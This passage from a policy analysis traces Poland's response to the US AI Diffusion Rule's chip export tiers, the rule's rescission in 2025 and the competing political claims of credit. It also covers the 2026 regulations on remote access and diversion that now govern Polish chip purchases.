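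Other EU countries in Tier 2 mostly lobbied through the EU. The Baltic Times' *Latvia joins Baltic concerns over US decision to restrict AI chip exports* (2025) reported a joint statement by Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which warned of artificial divisions in the single market and damage to their national AI industries. The three governments said they were ready to work with the Commission and the US administration. Estonia's prime minister had already spoken to the responsible commissioner and expected the Commission to pass on the country's concerns, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'*. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called the decision ungrounded and thoughtless and said it would harm the United States as well. Like Poland, he objected partly because Washington had restricted its own NATO allies.

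### Waiting for Washington

The Commission made little headway with the Trump administration in its first weeks. On 19 February Leopoldo Rubinacci, deputy head of the Commission's trade department, appeared before the European Parliament's trade committee. Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy* reports that several members were surprised, and some annoyed, that he knew so little about why the restrictions treated EU countries differently. Rubinacci replied that the Commission had asked its American counterparts, but the United States had "simply not given us an explanation". The US embassy had also given Polish officials no explanation five weeks earlier.

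Rubinacci told the committee that the Commission wanted a negotiated settlement and still had until mid-May, when the restrictions were due to take effect. But the talks were on hold because the US officials were waiting for decisions on AI policy. The delay makes Standerski's optimism in March harder to explain, unless Poland had learned something that the Commission had not. The committee also had a larger dispute to deal with. Trump had just raised tariffs on steel and aluminium, and most of its questions that day were about how the EU would respond.

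The formal comment period ran until 15 May. Standerski told a Sejm committee on 5 February that the new US government planned to review feedback from Poland, other countries and companies until that date, Polskie Radio reported. The Commission and member states were also preparing comments for BIS, according to Bertuzzi and Pandiello. In his March letters, Standerski wrote that several Polish ministries were analysing the rule in detail so that Poland could submit its position by the deadline, and that they planned more talks with American officials before then.

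Some European business groups did file comments on the rule. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, published its comment on 12 May, the day before BIS announced the rescission. It objected to the unequal treatment of EU members and NATO allies, and urged the new administration to abandon its predecessor's approach. The Czech Confederation of Industry proposed a more technical fix. It wanted BIS to manage the small risk from countries like Czechia within Country Group A, an existing category that included NATO allies and partners in export control agreements. That would have helped Poland too, and Washington could have done it without accepting any argument about the single market.

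It is unclear whether Poland sent the comment Standerski had promised. BIS's public file on the rule showed 67 comments on 16 May, but the count does not show who sent them. Polish officials may have dropped the plan to comment when BIS announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule.

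## The May 2025 rescission: its causes and what Poland gained

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. It said they would also have harmed US relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

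The diplomatic reason was close to what Polish ministers had argued since January, although the release named none of the countries. Kessler's statement was more partisan, rejecting the Biden administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies" and promising to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries". BIS said a replacement rule would follow, but did not say what it would contain or which countries would count as trusted.

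The US continued trying to keep chips from China. The same day it announced the rescission, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips for Chinese AI models, and on protecting supply chains from diversion. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that companies got extra duties to check their business partners, while countries the rule would have limited became open to collaboration on AI.

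### Eighteen months on the books

The department had not formally rescinded the rule. BIS needed a new regulation to remove it and had only announced that it planned to publish one. Some news reports, including *Trump administration officially rescinds Biden's AI diffusion rules* (Szkutak, 2025), nevertheless said that the department had "formally rescinded" the rule. The department's own wording varied between the web version of its press release, which "announced" a rescission, and the PDF version, which "initiated" one.

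Exporters had to decide whether to follow published rules that BIS had said it would not enforce. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quoted Felice Laird, a former Commerce Department official who runs a trade compliance consultancy, as telling a BIS advisory committee in June: "Either fix it or don't." She said she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published. A supplier who took that advice would have applied for a licence before sending a large order to Poland.

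In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Commerce Department had told GAO that it had only begun the rescission and that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO agreed that the rescission was unfinished, but found that the blanket order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule because it suspended licensing and reporting duties for every company concerned. GAO therefore concluded that the department had to submit the order to Congress.

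BIS had already drafted a regulation by then. On 26 February 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations announced that it had received a final rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). The new rule was part of the same rulemaking as the AI Diffusion Rule, and the government's regulatory agenda had said that BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule.

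BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mainly about foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. It removed the worldwide licence requirement on which the country caps depended, and stated that the rule "has never been enforced". By then, Poland had been in Tier 2 on paper for 22 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted that BIS kept a few parts of the old rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing. None of the surviving parts the firm describes is a quota for Poland.

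### Blame and credit in Poland

The announcement came five days before the first round of Poland's presidential election, and both main political camps claimed credit for it. Gawkowski said that "representatives of the Polish government have been actively advocating for this change", according to *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025), a report by Polish Radio's English service. Sikorski credited his conversation with Rubio.

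The rival claim came from Karol Nawrocki, a historian who later won the presidential election with the backing of the opposition Law and Justice party (PiS). He had met Trump at the White House on 1 May. After the announcement he wrote on X that he had urged "senior White House officials and congressional leaders" to reverse the rule. Filip Styczynski, of the Center for Intermarium Studies in Washington, made the fullest case for him in an opinion article for The Washington Times (2025) two days before the vote. Styczynski argued that Nawrocki had persuaded Trump, and that Gawkowski's claim of a government success was false.

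The two camps had been arguing about blame since January, when the opposition MP Krzysztof Szczucki linked the limits to Poland's unfinished cybersecurity law. Styczynski went further and presented the exclusion as proof that Prime Minister Donald Tusk lacked international influence. He also wrote that Biden had "removed" Poland from a list of close allies, but BIS drew up the list for this rule, and Poland had never been on it.

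Little evidence supports the charge that a better-connected government would have kept Poland out of Tier 2. Styczynski points out that Tusk and Sikorski had insulted Trump, but the Biden administration drew up the list of Tier 1 countries. That list also left out every other country that had joined the EU since 2004, whatever party governed there. A fairer criticism is that the Polish government was caught unawares. Gawkowski complained that the Americans had not informed Poland, but an ally with good contacts in the Commerce Department might at least have heard that a worldwide rule was coming.

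### Why Washington dropped the rule

Nawrocki's claim rests on the timing and on one comment from the White House. He met Trump 12 days before the announcement. Styczynski also listed meetings with Rubio, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee. The broadcaster TV Republika then quoted James Hewitt, a spokesman for the National Security Council, as saying, "Nawrocki conveyed the urgent need to repeal these regulations."

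If the quotation is accurate, it is good evidence that Nawrocki raised the subject. It includes no claim that Trump or anyone else changed their mind as a result, although Styczynski treats it as confirmation that Trump did. The White House also had a reason to be generous to Nawrocki, since it had published photographs of him with Trump during the campaign, and Nawrocki said Trump had told him he would win. TV Republika, a conservative critic of the government, was not a neutral source either. According to the Polish news site 300Polityka (2025), Nawrocki had told reporters outside the White House that American politicians were hearing about attacks on the station.

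Marek Wałkuski, Polish Radio's Washington correspondent, wrote that the decision had "nothing to do with Nawrocki's meeting with Trump", citing an April Reuters report that Trump saw chip policy as leverage in trade negotiations. The report shows that the administration was thinking about using chip policy for its own purposes before Nawrocki arrived, but it cannot prove that the conversation on 1 May had no effect.

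The dates also weaken the argument from timing. Szkutak wrote that the announcement followed "a week or so of rumors", which puts the first rumours only a few days after Nawrocki's visit. GAO cites a PDF of the press release whose file name begins with "05.07", so BIS may have been drafting it by 7 May. The compliance date of 15 May is enough to explain why the administration acted that week, because it had to announce the rescission by then if it wanted to spare companies from the rule.

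The government's claim rests on a longer record of lobbying, but there is similarly little evidence that the lobbying worked. Styczynski reported that White House sources saw no evidence of lobbying by Tusk's government. That is hard to believe, since Polish officials had raised the matter with the State and Commerce Departments in January and Sikorski had met Rubio in February. But the only evidence that any of this influenced the new administration is Sikorski's statement that Rubio had taken Poland's arguments into account. The Commerce Department, which was responsible for the rule, mentioned neither Rubio nor Poland when it announced the rescission.

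Both Polish accounts also do not easily explain why every Tier 2 country got the same relief. Polish officials had asked Washington to move Poland, or all EU members, to Tier 1. A concession to Poland would have looked like a change to the list of 18 countries. Instead, the administration abandoned the tiers, which helped dozens of governments that had no part in Poland's campaign. Poland's complaints may still have added to the impression that the rule was annoying friendly countries, and BIS did cite diplomatic harm as a reason for the rescission. But complaints from the EU and other governments may have had the same effect.

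American companies had more at stake in the rule as a whole. Nvidia and chip industry lobby groups protested against it, PAP reported, and Microsoft had pressed Trump's team to ease the limits for a group of allies. BIS's first stated reason, the burden on companies and the damage to innovation, is essentially the industry's complaint. The bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one in another statement, quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Industry pressure is consistent with both the official reasons and the worldwide scope of the relief, though this evidence does not show that any particular company swayed the decision.

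Wałkuski's trade explanation is also plausible, and American observers took it seriously. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* mentioned speculation that the administration would bring chip controls into its bilateral trade talks, and suggested that countries outside the "low-risk" group might use those talks to get better access. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* also reported that a replacement policy might be tied to the tariff negotiations. Fixed quotas would have left Trump less room to bargain country by country. But a negotiator who wanted concessions for chips would not normally lift the limits on everyone first. The trade motive therefore helps explain why Trump might have wanted a different system, but it is a weaker explanation of why Poland got relief without any known concession.

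A simpler motive was that the rule was Biden's. Trump had already withdrawn Biden's broader AI policy of October 2023 in his first days in office, as Engadget noted, and Kessler's statement attacked the previous administration by name. American companies were also asking the administration to act, and a deadline was approaching, so it did not need much persuading from Poland. The Polish appeals probably helped a little, but there is no good evidence that either Nawrocki's or the government's was decisive.

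### What changed for Polish buyers

The rescission put Poland back roughly where it had been before January 2025. Under the earlier controls, BIS required licences to send advanced chips to countries in three groups, based on national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. Poland is in none of them. A Polish university or data-centre operator could again order any number of chips without a licence, unless the buyer or the intended use fell under a separate restriction.

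Poland had expected to use only a fraction of its cap, so the larger benefits were indirect. The limits on American cloud companies building in Poland lapsed, as did the licence requirements that would have divided the EU's single market. For investors, Poland was no longer at a disadvantage to Germany, though they still had to wait 18 months to see what BIS would replace the rule with.

Poland did not get the status its ministers had asked for, however. In Tier 1 it would have been one of a small group of favoured partners. After the rescission it had the same freedom to buy chips as Germany, but so did many countries that had no alliance with the United States. The rescission removed the ranking Sikorski had complained about, but it gave Poland no guarantee of better treatment if Washington rationed chips again.

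### Poland's access since the rescission

Two months after the announcement, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan and an executive order to promote American AI exports. Wójtowicz (2025), in *USA przedstawiły plan działania dla AI*, a commentary for PISM, wrote that the administration wanted to sell complete packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models and security software. She expected interested countries to have to negotiate individual agreements and perhaps adapt their own regulations, which could weaken EU laws such as the AI Act. Accepting the packages would increase Poland's dependence on American technology, while openly opposing them could damage its relations with Washington. The programme offered Poland another way to buy chips but did not restore a limit on ordinary purchases. The licence requirements that BIS set in November 2026 do not depend on whether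 a country has bought a package.

The EU and the United States also included chips in their joint trade statement of August 2025. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres and to work with Washington on security requirements to stop technology from leaking to countries of concern. The United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place. This supports Wałkuski's view that Trump saw chips as part of trade policy. For Poland, the statement was a political signal that Washington wanted to sell to the whole EU, but it did not allocate any chips to Poland or change the licensing rules.

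Poland's direct talks with Washington in 2026 produced little on AI chips. The *Joint Statement on the Strategic Dialogue* (Polish government, 2026), which the two countries issued on 30 April, covers defence, energy, critical minerals and technology security, but not chips. Both governments agreed that reducing their dependence on "high-risk vendors in sensitive sectors" was important, an issue Szczucki had raised in January 2025. The agreement had no immediate effect on what Polish buyers could import, but progress on this issue might make it easier for Poland to present itself as a safe destination if Washington brought back country rankings.

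In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure supply chains for AI. Korba reports in *Europa idzie na wojnę z Chinami. USA sojusznikiem* that the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined separately at the same time. Greece had been in Tier 2 like Poland, so the old ranking evidently did not stop a country from joining on its own. Unless Poland signed at another time, it takes part only through the EU. Membership could give a government a voice in future American decisions about supply chains, but Polish buyers did not need it to obtain chips.

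Gawkowski met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around a G20 meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. On 3 September he said that Poland had received assurances of further American investment and that Lutnick would encourage US companies to invest there, according to netTG.pl's *Gawkowski*. They also discussed cybersecurity and closer cooperation with American AI companies. If those companies build data centres in Poland, the country will have more computing power. But Gawkowski reported no commitment on chip exports, and the account of Lutnick's promises comes from Gawkowski himself.

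The November 2026 regulation matters more because it sets the legal terms on which Poland can buy chips. It removes the tiers and requires licences for exports to five additional countries where BIS considers chips unusually likely to be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Poland is not one of them, so ordinary Polish orders still need no licence.

Polish data centres with Chinese customers do face a new restriction. BIS had maintained since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Under the new regulation, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.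 That is about 760 H100s at the conversion rate used for the old country caps. Morrison Foerster warned that BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator could not avoid the limit by spreading work across several sites. Centres that already served such customers above the limit had 90 days to get a licence. The regulation exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

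The restriction applies equally in Germany and Poland, as does an older one on selling to Chinese-owned buyers. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau need licences wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese-owned data centre in Warsaw would therefore need a licence that a Polish-owned one would not.

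Washington can still rank countries. The November regulation lets the commerce secretary add others to the group of five after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Under the same regulation, countries that tolerate evasion could face new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Poland's access in late 2026 is therefore free of quotas but not guaranteed. Keeping it may depend on how Poland would stop a buyer from passing chips or computing power on to China, a question its ministers left largely unanswered in 2025.
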